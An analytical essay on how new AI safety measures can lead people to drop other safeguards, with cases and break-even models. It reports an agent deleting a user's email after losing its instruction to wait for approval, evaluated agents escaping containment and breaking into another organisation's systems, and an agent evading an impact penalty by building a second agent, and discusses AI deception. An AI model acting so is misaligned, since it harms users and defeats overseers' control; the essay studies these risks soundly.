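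OpenAI twice delayed its planned erotica feature, then shelved it in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to a Financial Times story summarised in The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that the company said it first wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. In September the restrictions still applied and the feature had no launch date, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

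In August 2026, OpenAI also launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with tighter limits on content about self-harm, violence and eating disorders. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, took this as proof that the company could make the product safer for adults too and chose not to. But in October, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that the protections were not working as promised, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*. Parents who believed the announcement may have supervised their children less as a result, but nobody has measured this.

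### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described on X how an AI agent called OpenClaw had deleted her email. She had told it to suggest messages to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. This worked for weeks on a small test inbox, so she let it into her real one. The real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the conversation, and it lost the instruction to wait in the process. It began deleting messages, and Yue had to run to her computer because she could not stop it from her phone.

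After the instruction to ask first had seemed to work for weeks, Yue gave up another safeguard, the restriction to an inbox where mistakes didn't matter. She wrote that the weeks of success had made her overconfident, so this is the clearest of the four cases of a lulling effect. However, her explanation is one person's account of her own motives, written after the event.

The weeks of success were weak evidence because the test inbox was too small to trigger the fault. Yue's job also makes it hard to dismiss the case as a beginner's error. In the exchange over whitelisting, Turner doubted that people who had thought seriously about catastrophic risk would be fooled by a measure that worked on a small scale. The stakes with an inbox are far lower, and Yue might have been much more careful with a dangerous system, but her expertise did not stop her from trusting an unrepresentative test.

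### When nothing goes wrong for a long time

Yue changed her mind about the agent within weeks, but organisations can become less careful over years. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies an idea that the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed in her study of the *Challenger* disaster. In the normalisation of deviance, people break a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions they see the practice as normal. This can happen even when nobody is reckless or dishonest.

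Sagan blamed the *Challenger* launch partly on managers' trust in a backup ring, but Vaughan traced it to earlier flights, on which engineers had seen hot gas erode the O-rings. Each shuttle that returned safely made the next launch easier to approve. Eventually, instead of supporters having to prove that a launch was safe, those who wanted a delay had to prove that it was unsafe. A good record can lead people to drop safeguards even without a new safety measure, and an impact measure that prevents small accidents would help to produce such a record.

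Barkett and colleagues describe four mechanisms and argue that all of them operate at AI companies:

- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle to the next release.
- False assurance from prior success leads people to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety.
- Structural secrecy keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, simply because work is divided among teams that report to different managers.
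- Independent oversight erodes as regulators and companies come to cooperate more closely.

Barkett and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes, one in 2018 and one in 2019, because of faulty flight-control software. Boeing's own employees had done much of the safety certification work on behalf of the American regulator. Barkett and colleagues compare this to AI companies that write their own safety policies, run the evaluations and decide what to do about the results.

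When a model passes its evaluations and causes no disaster after release, people may take this as evidence that the model is safe and the evaluations work. They then presume that the next model is safe too, although it is more capable. Barkett and colleagues say that the danger is no longer hypothetical, and cite an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped their containment and broke into another organisation's systems. That incident shows that a safeguard failed, but it doesn't by itself show that earlier success had led anyone to weaken it.

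The argument rests on an analogy with three disasters chosen because investigators had documented them thoroughly. The analogy can show how the process works but not how often it ends in disaster, because it leaves out companies that faced similar pressures and had no accident. Barkett and colleagues concede that they have no conclusive evidence. Safety researchers have left AI companies, and companies have rewritten their safety policies, but both could also happen when organisations are learning in difficult conditions. AI developers also discuss these risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did.

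Barkett and colleagues suggest looking at what prompts companies to change their safety policies. If companies are learning, the policies should change after new evidence about risk. If deviance is becoming normal, the policies should loosen after competitive events, such as a rival's release. They leave this comparison to future work. It would be a better test of displacement than any single case, because it would include revisions that strengthened a policy as well as those that weakened it.

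### When mistakes are cheap to undo

A safeguard can also weaken through a change to one number in the software. Under Bhatia and Neuman's hypothesis about automatic rollback, that number is how sure an agent must be before it acts without asking. A simple model shows why developers might lower it. Suppose the agent estimates a probability p that an action is what the user wants. Interrupting the user to ask costs the developer an amount c, and a mistaken action costs the developer L. If the agent acts without asking, the expected cost is (1 − p)L, so it pays the developer to have the agent ask only when:

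p < 1 − c/L

Suppose that interrupting the user with a question costs the developer 50 cents in lost goodwill, and a mistake costs $10 in refunds and support. The agent should then ask whenever its chance of being right is below 95%. If automatic rollback cuts the cost of a mistake to $1, the threshold drops to 50%. A developer who lowers the threshold for this reason is responding to a lower cost, without misjudging the risk.

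But suppose one mistake in fifty cannot be undone and costs the user $200, an average of $4 per mistake. If we include the user's losses, the right threshold was about 96% before rollback and is 90% afterwards. A small reduction is therefore reasonable, but the rest of the drop to 50% shifts costs onto the user.

User data may not reveal the problem. Bhatia and Neuman point out that nobody can observe what a user intended, so developers tune these thresholds by how often users accept the results. Acceptance measures what people will tolerate, so if most errors disappear unnoticed in the background, users will probably complain less and the lower threshold will seem justified.

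People who see constant warnings learn to approve them without reading. Partly for this reason, Anthropic let an automatic check replace many of Claude Code's approval prompts. Bhatia and Neuman support rollback and want each rollback to count against the agent's record, much as aviation safety programmes record near misses.

### Rivals

Competition can also lead a developer to drop the impact measure itself. According to Turner, disaster follows as soon as one person discards the measure or sets it too loosely. Suppose ten developers use the measure and each independently has a 5% chance of abandoning it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If competitive pressure then led others to follow, even more developers would abandon it.

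Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, used a game to study decisions about safety. They recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. An unsafe choice also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe rival.

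The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each additional round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

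The rules make it costly to stay safe against an unsafe rival. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, a player who makes the same choice every time can expect these totals:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At the two higher risks, players who always choose unsafe do worse than a pair who both stay safe. But a player facing a rival who is always unsafe still does better by copying the rival than by always staying safe. Even a safe pair is unstable, because the greatest temptation is to skip one precaution while the rival keeps them all. At a maximum risk of 90%, a single unsafe round out of nine wins the prize with only a 10% chance of a setback and raises that player's expected total from 59 to about 99.

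The main analysis covered 338 people and 2,888 decisions. The results supported neither of the researchers' preregistered predictions. Players facing a 90% maximum risk played no more safely than those facing 60%, and a separate measure of players' willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, differed from the other two, but the main text and a figure caption contradict each other on whether it chose the unsafe option more or less often.

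Fernández Domingos and Han also found that the rival's previous move was the most consistent predictor of a player's choice. Among players who had just chosen safe and were at an average position in the race, the odds of choosing unsafe next were about 80% higher when the rival had just chosen unsafe (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.

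The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, players were more likely to choose unsafe the further behind they were. This association was barely significant at the 0.05 level (coefficient for each step ahead = −0.296, p = 0.048), and p rose to 0.113 when the analysis did not control for each player's first move. After the other three combinations of moves, the estimates imply little effect or a slight one in the opposite direction.

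The experiment therefore gives some reason to think that people respond to a rival's carelessness, and less reason to think that falling behind makes them careless. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that even the response to a rival may not be causal, since each move depends on everything that came before. The players also risked only their own points, whereas an AI company can harm others. The experiment did not introduce a new safety measure, so it does not test displacement.

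### Conditions that favour displacement

Five conditions seem likely to make displacement more common among AI developers and users. The table compares them with the four cases and, for Uber, covers only the second operator.

| Condition | Uber's second operator | GPT-4o update | ChatGPT erotica plan | Yue's inbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other safeguard is costly | yes, fewer test cars | yes, a delayed release | probably, lost custom | yes, no help with real email |
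| Its benefit is hard to see | yes | yes | partly | yes |
| Success is easy to show | partly, simpler recording | yes, test scores | partly, crisis simulations | yes, weeks of good results |
| One party decides | yes | yes | no, others objected successfully | yes |
| Rivals are close | not documented | not documented | yes | no |
| Outcome | safeguard dropped | warning overruled | restriction kept | safeguard dropped |

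Uber's statement that using one operator allowed it to run more cars directly supports cost as a reason for dropping safeguards. There is also good evidence that it matters whether a safeguard's benefit is hidden. Uber restored the second operator after a death had shown how useful one might be, and OpenAI gave testers' impressions more weight after the GPT-4o update had shown what they could detect. In both cases, the burden of the safeguard was about the same as before, but its value had become obvious. However, public criticism and pressure from regulators also increased, and may have mattered as much.

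The cases of the GPT-4o update and Yue's inbox support the idea that easily shown success encourages displacement, because the people who made the decisions in both cases gave such success as their reason. In Uber's case, it was easy to show that the tablet simplified one task, but nobody claimed that it had made the car safer.

The evidence that it matters who decides comes mostly from comparing one case with three others. OpenAI kept its restriction on erotica after staff, advisers and investors objected, whereas in the other three cases one company or person could act alone. This fits Hedlund's condition that people must be free to change their behaviour. But the erotica plan also carried an unusual risk of embarrassment, and investors may be much less willing to defend an obscure safeguard that slows a profitable product.

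The role of close rivals in dropping safeguards is largely conjecture. The experiment suggests that people may copy a rival's unsafe choices, and OpenAI's competitors already offered what OpenAI planned to allow. But OpenAI shelved that plan, and Yue had no rival. None of the four cases documents a developer that dropped a safeguard both because a new measure seemed to work and because a competitor was close behind.

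## When a safety measure leads to a deployment that would have been withheld

Uber removed its second operator, and Yue let her agent into her real inbox, when the systems were already running. A developer can also drop an earlier safeguard, the decision not to release a system at all. While the system is unreleased, it cannot harm anyone through ordinary use. A new safety measure may lower the risk enough that the developer decides to release the system, exposing people to the remaining risk when they would otherwise have faced none.

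### The dangerous valley

Take an invented company with an AI agent that is ready for release. Releasing it would earn the company $10 million and benefit customers by another $5 million. A serious accident would cost the company $50 million and other people $450 million. If the chance of an accident is p, the expected results of release, in millions of dollars, are:

- for the company: 10 − 50p
- for society, including the company: 15 − 500p

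The company gains from release if p is below 20%, but society gains only if p is below 3%. The dangerous valley is the range between 3% and 20%, where the company gains from release but society loses.

| Safety | Chance of an accident | Company's result from release | Society's result from release | Company's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | −$10 million | −$185 million | withhold |
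| Middle | 10% | +$5 million | −$35 million | release |
| High | 1% | +$9.5 million | +$10 million | release |

A measure that cuts the risk from 40% to 10% makes the agent four times safer but leaves society $35 million worse off, because the company would not have released the agent without it. But if the risk had started at 15%, the company would have released the agent anyway, at an expected loss to society of $60 million, and a measure that cut the risk to 10% would have saved $25 million. In this example, a measure does harm only if it lowers the risk from above 20% to between 3% and 20%.

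Nobody in the example is mistaken. Guest and colleagues, who describe the valley, likewise assume that the developer judges the risk fairly accurately, so this problem differs from the false sense of security they also discuss. The cause is cost-shifting, as it was when the travel company dropped its review. Better information can even make the outcome worse. If the company had wrongly put the risk at 25% when it was 10%, it would have expected to lose $2.5 million and held the agent back. An accurate test would then have led the company to release it.

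The valley exists whenever the company's share of the benefits is larger than its share of the harm. Here the company gets two-thirds of the benefits and bears a tenth of the harm. If the two shares were equal, the company and society would have the same threshold for deployment, and there would be no valley.

A safety measure can also make a product more useful, which widens the range of risks that the company would accept but society would not. Guest and colleagues point out that a very badly aligned system may stay unreleased partly because it has little use. If the measure makes the agent pleasant enough to earn the company $15 million instead of $10 million, the company will release it at any risk below 30%, while society's threshold rises only from 3% to 4%.

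The same reasoning applies to regulators and others who influence the decision, and to the earlier decision to start or continue training. Guest and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable system might be dangerous even during training or limited use, so keeping it from the public does not remove all the risk.

It is hard to say how often a safety measure leads a developer to release a system it would otherwise have withheld, since outsiders seldom learn that a company has held a system back, let alone what would change its mind. OpenAI's shelved erotica feature is a small example of a release that better protections might revive. But a developer under strong commercial pressure may release at almost any level of safety, in which case the measure doesn't affect whether the system is released.

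### Safety improvements in a race

Waiting is riskier when a rival might deploy first. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that race to be the first to use a powerful technology successfully, such as a military application of AI. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance of moving up a level after each round. In every round, it chooses whether to deploy and, if so, which version. A more capable version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. A state can reduce this risk by deploying a version one level below the best it can build. At the highest level of knowledge the technology is perfectly safe, but a state that waits until then may lose.

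The winner's payoff is 0, and the loser's is −e, where e is a number between 0 and 1 that Stafford and colleagues call enmity. A disaster gives both states −1, so it is always worse than losing.

A much simpler invented game shows why safety improvements can backfire under these payoffs. Two states with equal knowledge each choose either a cautious version, with a 5% risk of disaster, or a capable version, with a higher risk r. The state with the more capable version deploys first, and a coin toss decides if both choose the same version. Whoever deploys first either causes a disaster or wins. If both states are cautious, each has an expected loss of 0.05 + 0.95 × e/2. A state that switches to the capable version is certain to deploy first, so its expected loss is just r. Switching therefore pays when:

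r < 0.05 + 0.95 × e/2

This threshold is about 19% when enmity is 0.3 and about 34% when it is 0.6.

| Risk of the capable version | Enmity 0.3 | Enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | both cautious, 5% | both cautious, 5% |
| 25% | both cautious, 5% | both capable, 25% |
| 15% | both capable, 15% | both capable, 15% |

The second and third percentages in each row give the chance of disaster in the safest outcome that neither state would abandon on its own. Lowering the capable version's risk of disaster from 25% to 15% triples the chance of disaster between the milder rivals, because they no longer hold back from using it. It cuts the chance by two-fifths between the bitter rivals, who were already using the capable version. The milder rivals would be better off than at the start only if the capable version became safer than the cautious one.

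The full model behaves in much the same way. In one example, enmity is 0.3, the cautious version has a 5% risk, and one state is ahead. If the risk of a state's most capable version is above about 20%, neither state deploys while the gap lasts, and both use the cautious version if the laggard catches up. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits, but the leader deploys a cautious version, and both would use their most capable versions if the laggard caught up. Below about 17%, both deploy their most capable versions at every stage. Further safety improvements then only reduce the risk, because neither state is still holding back.

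Less enmity between states never raises the risk of disaster in the model's safest equilibrium. But it makes a small safety improvement more likely to backfire, because states that dislike each other less already hold back more. This is awkward for researchers who share safety methods mainly with friendly, cautious developers.

Stafford and colleagues apply the result to autonomous weapons. Major powers had refrained from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons for fear of terrible mistakes, they wrote, but governments might decide after partial progress on safety that such weapons were safe enough. They suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share results until the results would substantially reduce the risk. Alternatively, researchers could try to make a less powerful version of the technology safer, so that states choose it over the dangerous one. Impact measures seem well suited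 to the second approach, since they usually make a system more cautious but reduce its performance.

That trade creates its own danger if it makes one developer fall behind. In the model, the lagging developer gambles on a risky version when enmity is high and even its cruder technology has a decent chance of winning. In that case, catching up lowers the overall risk because the developer can get the same performance more safely. With less enmity or weaker technology, the developer waits, and catching up raises the risk. Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment gave only weak evidence that players who fell behind became careless.

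The thresholds depend on numbers that Stafford and colleagues chose for illustration, and nobody has measured the enmity between real rivals on the scale they use. The general pattern is more robust, since it also appears when a disaster harms only the state that caused it, when there are more than two racers, and when no level of knowledge is perfectly safe.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) also finds that limited help can increase risk even when greater help would reduce it. In its model, developers divide computing power between safety and performance. A large enough subsidy to one developer brings the probability of a disaster as close to zero as desired, because rivals can no longer compete and the developer can concentrate on safety. But subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes a disaster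 more likely.

### Postponing failure until it is worse

On the far side of the valley, society gains from release. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, make a more pessimistic argument, in which there may be no far side. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Chalk is a safety device, but it will only help her fall from higher up, so it would be wrong to give it to her. They argue that AI may be in the same position, on four premises:

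1. Certain failure: a safety failure will occur, such as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. Getting worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. Comparison: with safety measures, we expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails than without them.
4. Common decency: we should not do something if we expect it to make things go worse.

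Together, these premises imply that we should not provide AI safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a philosophical puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a conclusion very hard to believe. They do not extend the argument to safety measures in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not help the instruments become more dangerous.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the premises. Imagine three generations of AI, in which a failure would cost 1, 10 and 100 units. The first two generations each have a 50% chance of failing without a safety measure and a 20% chance with one. The third is certain to fail if people build it, but they stop development after any failure. The expected damage is:

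- without the measure: 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 100 = 28
- with the measure: 0.2 × 1 + 0.16 × 10 + 0.64 × 100 = 65.8

The measure more than doubles the damage, because it makes people much more likely to reach the third generation. Changing either of the two main assumptions reverses the result:

| Third generation | After a failure | Damage without the measure | Damage with the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
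| certain to fail | development stops | 28 | 65.8 |
| fails as often as the others | development stops | 15.5 | 14.6 |
| certain to fail | development continues | 105.5 | 102.2 |

Optimists reject the premise that failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues answer that making disasters rarer isn't enough, because the longer the wait for the next one, the worse it will be. Safety has to improve faster than danger grows, and if the possible damage has no limit, safety must come arbitrarily close to perfect. They see three obstacles to this. Every safety mechanism depends on fallible people, rules or devices. Near-perfect safety needs much finer control than causing damage does. And if developers use AI itself to keep safety and danger in balance, random fluctuations will sometimes lead to harm, with worse results the later this happens.

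These are good reasons to expect safety to be difficult, but certain failure is a much stronger claim. A constant 1% risk each year gives a 63% chance of failure within a century and more than 99% within five centuries, so any fixed risk does eventually lead to failure. A measure that delays failure by a century may still be worth having, particularly if people use the time to reduce the risk further. In the second row of the table, a measure helps slightly even though one system in five still fails.

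Holists accept that safety measures make the first failure worse but say we should not judge the measures by that failure. They argue that people might learn more from a serious failure than from a minor one, or that the benefits of AI might outweigh even a final catastrophe. The catastrophe might also be coming anyway, in which case there is good reason to prevent smaller ones before it.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that if helping makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse, and that lessons may spread too slowly to keep up with AI. They consider the benefits too speculative to justify the risk, because an AI system that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus. They answer the last point by saying that catastrophe isn't certain, that an early disaster might make people more careful, and that AI that looks safe might attract funding and bring catastrophe sooner. They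 concede that the overall effect in such a case is complicated.

In their own example, a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack larger, but we should obviously save it. They treat this as a challenge to the comparison premise, but it seems to challenge "getting worse" instead, because the first attack is larger and yet the world is better. The third row of the table has the same structure. Postponing failure is harmful only if an early failure would have prevented a later and larger one, so the argument depends on an unstated assumption that people learn from small disasters.

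The remaining reply is mitigation, which means accepting that failure will come and limiting the damage, as a net would for the climber. On this view, a more powerful system's failure need not be worse. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary mitigation, such as antiviral drugs for a virus that an AI system spreads, unless it speeds up the development of more powerful AI. They expect mitigation to do little against a final catastrophe, because it faces the same obstacles as prevention and some damage, such as death, cannot be undone.

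They also argue that mitigation could make things worse by changing when failures happen. Even if the average date stays the same, a wider spread of dates raises the expected damage when the damage from a failure grows quickly over time. For example, if that damage doubles every year, a failure in year five does 32 units of damage, while a failure equally likely in year three or year seven does 68 units on average.

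### Is an impact measure a form of mitigation?

An impact measure both prevents failures and limits their size. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar device for climbers, handles fixed to the rock, which help a climber get higher but which she can also grab as she falls. They admit that such a device makes it harder to tell whether the "getting worse" claim is true, and that climbing with handles could be a great idea.

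In the example with three generations, suppose the measure also reduces the damage from each failure. Removing about 57% of the damage would lower the expected total from 65.8 to 28, the same as without any measure, and removing 90% would lower it to 6.6. But if the measure removes 90% in the first two generations and nothing in the third, the total is still about 64, because nearly all the damage comes from the third and most powerful system. An impact measure is therefore useful mitigation only if it still works on that system.

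A working impact penalty may limit the consequences if a designer gives an agent the wrong task. But if the agent has found a loophole in the penalty, such as building a second agent, the penalty won't help, and other safeguards, such as restricted access, would have to limit the damage.

AUP might also weaken the comparison premise, because it penalises an agent for gaining power. A highly capable system with little control over money, machines or other agents could fail less destructively than a weaker system with more control. This would be an advantage over chalk, but only if developers don't respond to the measure by giving the system more control themselves.

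### Problems that decision-makers cannot see

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it and are therefore unlikely to allow deployment until it is solved. Illegible problems are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may deploy a system that still has them. Dai argues that solving a legible problem can therefore do harm by bringing deployment forward and leaving less time to solve the illegible ones.

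For example, a company might plan to release a system as soon as it has fixed a visible fault. A large team could fix it in three years and a small team in five. Meanwhile, a few researchers need four years to fix a hidden fault that the company's leaders don't know about. With the large team, the company would release the system a year before the hidden fault is fixed, and with the small team a year after. Explaining the hidden fault to the leaders would also prevent the early release, because they would then wait. Dai therefore considers making an illegible problem legible almost as good as solving it.

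Dai's examples of legible problems are AI systems that help terrorists build bioweapons or openly express a wish to cause human extinction. Illegible problems are harder to illustrate because most readers will not recognise a good example as a real problem, but Dai's follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, lists several. These include that very good coordination between AI systems might concentrate power, and that AI needs to be competent at philosophy before people rely on it for safety research.

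Several readers doubted that leaders would delay deployment even for problems they understood. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push a company into deploying a system with a clearly demonstrated 20% chance of catastrophe. Dai replied that the argument could be limited to problems that actually delay deployment. That fixes the logic, but the argument may then apply to few problems.

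Another commenter distrusted any argument of the form "if we improve this, people will respond badly, so we shouldn't improve it". Dai answered that the common argument against making AI more capable has the same form, since a more capable system also does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it. The commenter thought capabilities research was different because it directly builds the dangerous thing.

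The most practical objection concerned Joe Carlsmith, whose move to Anthropic had prompted Dai's post. Carlsmith was joining the company to help design the specification for how its model Claude should behave. A critic of Dai's argument thought Anthropic was extremely unlikely to slow down because of a poor specification, so without Carlsmith, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon but with a worse one. The critic also said that problems often become easier to solve as they become legible, for instance because researchers can reproduce them in the lab, so the best time to work on a problem may be just after everyone has noticed it.

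In a footnote, Dai summarises an older reply from Paul Christiano that researchers may need to solve legible problems in present systems to gain the knowledge and skill for harder ones. Dai would still ask whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

Despite the replies, Dai's argument still applies to a fairly narrow class of work, which could include impact measures. A deleted inbox is about as legible as an AI failure can be, but few executives will have heard of an agent evading its penalty through a second agent. A measure that prevented the deletion but not the evasion could remove an obvious reason for caution. Customers may be holding back more than developers, since agents that delete email are already on the market and a bank or hospital may be waiting for them to become reliable.

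Some safety researchers have raised this worry about their own work. The 2023 paper "Representation Engineering" introduced a technique for finding patterns inside a neural network that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and for strengthening or weakening them. The researchers hoped to make AI systems less likely to pretend to share their developers' aims. But in assessing how the work might affect existential risk, they admitted that it might make people less worried about AI and encourage racing. On Dai's reasoning, the effect depends largely on how developers use the technique. Using it to reveal deception makes a hidden problem visible and gives leaders a reason to wait, while using it only to suppress detectable dishonesty may remove that reason even though subtler deception remains.

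## Weighing the measure against the safeguards it displaces

The argument's fourth premise is that people lose more protection by dropping other safeguards than they gain from the new measure. Whether this is true depends on how often the new measure and the other safeguards each miss problems, and on how likely people are to drop those safeguards. The first examples use invented numbers, but Anthropic has published enough about Claude Code to test the premise on a real product.

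### A break-even point

The calculation needs four quantities:

- r is the chance that an AI system attempts something harmful in a given period.
- s is the miss rate of the other safeguards taken together.
- m is the miss rate of the new measure.
- d is the probability that people drop the other safeguards because they have the measure.

Without the measure, harm occurs if the system attempts something harmful and the other safeguards miss it. With the measure, the attempt first has to get past the measure. If people have kept the other safeguards, it then has to get past those too, and if they have dropped them, nothing else is in its way. If the failures are independent, the risks are:

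- without the measure: r × s
- with the measure: r × m × [(1 − d) × s + d] = r × m × [s + d(1 − s)]

The measure does net harm if the second risk is larger than the first. The chance of an attempt, r, cancels out, and the condition becomes:

d > [s / (1 − s)] × [(1 − m) / m]

The first bracket is the probability that the other safeguards miss a harmful attempt, and the second is the probability that the measure catches one.

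Suppose a system makes 1,000 harmful attempts a year, the other safeguards miss 10% of them, and the measure independently misses 20%. Without the measure, 100 attempts a year succeed. With both, 20 succeed, and with the measure alone, 200 do. If d is the probability that people drop the other safeguards once the measure is in place, the expected number of successful attempts is 20 + 180d. The measure therefore lowers the expected harm if d is below about 0.44, even though it misses twice as many attempts as the safeguards it might replace.

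| Miss rate of the other safeguards | Measure misses 5% | Measure misses 20% | Measure misses 50% | Measure misses 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10% | never | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 30% | never | never | 0.43 | 0.05 |

The table gives the value of d above which the measure does net harm. "Never" means that the measure does no net harm even if everyone drops every other safeguard, which is the case whenever m is no larger than s. The top row shows that when the existing safeguards are very good, a little displacement is enough to do net harm. If those safeguards miss only 1% of harmful attempts, a 5% chance of losing them is enough to cancel the benefit of a measure that stops four attempts in five.

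For a product with many users, d can also stand for the share of harmful attempts that happen where users have dropped the other safeguards. If people instead keep the safeguards but apply them less carefully, the measure does net harm when the safeguards' miss rate rises above s/m. In the example, reviewers who used to miss 10% could miss up to 50% before the total risk rose.

Dividing d by the threshold gives the offset k from the traffic studies. If d is 0.22 and the threshold is 0.44, k is 0.5, and people lose half the benefit.

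### Shared failures and uncertain ones

The formula assumes independent failures. Suppose instead that the other safeguards miss 40% of the attempts that the measure misses, because both have the same weaknesses. With everything in place, 80 attempts a year now succeed instead of 20. The expected number becomes 80 + 120d, and the threshold falls from 0.44 to 0.17. In the extreme case, the measure catches nothing that the others would have missed, and 100 attempts succeed with or without it, so any displacement does net harm.

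Developers also rarely know m. In the earlier example using Bayes' rule, developers' confidence that their measure worked was 0.40 after it passed an easy test and 0.89 after it passed a hard one. If the measure either works completely or not at all, m is the chance that it does not work, which is 0.60 after the easy test and 0.11 after the hard one. With other safeguards that miss 10%, the thresholds are about 0.07 and 0.90, so a pass on the easy test would justify almost no relaxation, while a pass on the hard one would justify a good deal. But a manager who sees only the word "passed" may relax equally in both cases.

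The average also doesn't show how much harm could occur in a particular year. A measure with an 11% chance of being useless produces the same expected harm as one that reliably misses 11% of attempts. But if people have dropped all other safeguards, the first lets through either none of the 1,000 harmful attempts or all of them, whereas the second lets through about 110.

### More use, more attempts

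A measure can raise risk even if people drop nothing, because they may use the system more or give it riskier work. Let g be the exposure factor, the number of harmful attempts with the measure divided by the number without it. The measure then does net harm if:

g × m × [s + d(1 − s)] > s

If d is zero, this simplifies to g > 1/m. To meet that condition, a measure that misses 20% of attempts would have to lead to more than five times as many attempts, which is a large increase for a system already in use. If the developer would otherwise have withheld the system, as in the dangerous valley, any number of attempts meets the condition, because there would have been none without the measure.

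Displacement and extra use can do harm together even when neither would alone. In the main example, a 20% chance of dropping the other safeguards raises the expected number of successful attempts only to 56, below the original 100. But if the number of attempts also rises by 80%, the expected number of successes is about 101.

### Two studies with a break-even point

*When are declines in condom use while using PrEP a concern?* (Grant, Mukandavire and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar calculation for pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), the drugs that prevent HIV infection. It estimates how far sex workers in Johannesburg who start PrEP could reduce their condom use without raising their HIV risk, assuming that a condom cuts the risk of transmission by 85%. A woman who used condoms 90% of the time, and took PrEP so irregularly that it was only 35% effective, could reduce her condom use by 17%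 before her risk increased. The simple formula gives almost the same answer. Her condom use leaves 23.5% of the risk and PrEP leaves 65%, so the threshold is 0.165. A woman who had used condoms only 30% of the time could stop completely, because even poorly taken PrEP would protect her better.

No trial had yet reported a fall in condom use, so these figures describe how much people could safely change their behavior and don't measure how much they do. They also cover only HIV. Grant and colleagues included other sexually transmitted infections because these make HIV easier to pass on, but a woman who stops using condoms also loses protection against the infections themselves.

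In one study of AI agents, the change in behaviour apparently went past the break-even point. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action and let through 96 of 238 overreaching actions (40%). Another group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and let through 148 of 245 (60%).

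The rules blocked only 31 actions outright, a miss rate of 87%, because participants mostly chose "ask". People without rules missed 40%. To match that, people and automatic approvals together would have had to let through only 46% of the actions the rules didn't block. They let through 69%. Participants approved most of these when asked, and they approved actions more readily than the group without rules did.

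Yan did not test whether writing rules made people feel protected. The group with rules saw a question only if it had chosen "ask", so the two groups did not answer quite the same questions. Yan also recruited some of the second group later, without random assignment. People may also welcome an action they did not request, as 88% of the first group evidently did when the assistant offered to call the airport about a flight.

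### What the calculation leaves out

The formula gives every harmful attempt equal weight. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 attempts would each do 1 unit of damage and the other ten would each do 1,000. The existing safeguards miss 10% of both kinds, so the expected damage is 1,099 units. A new measure misses only 2% of the small attempts but all of the large ones. Replacing the old safeguards with it would lower the overall miss rate to about 3% but raise the expected damage to about 10,020 units. Weighting each miss by its damage would correct this, but developers would need to know how the measure performs on severe attempts, which they have seen least often.

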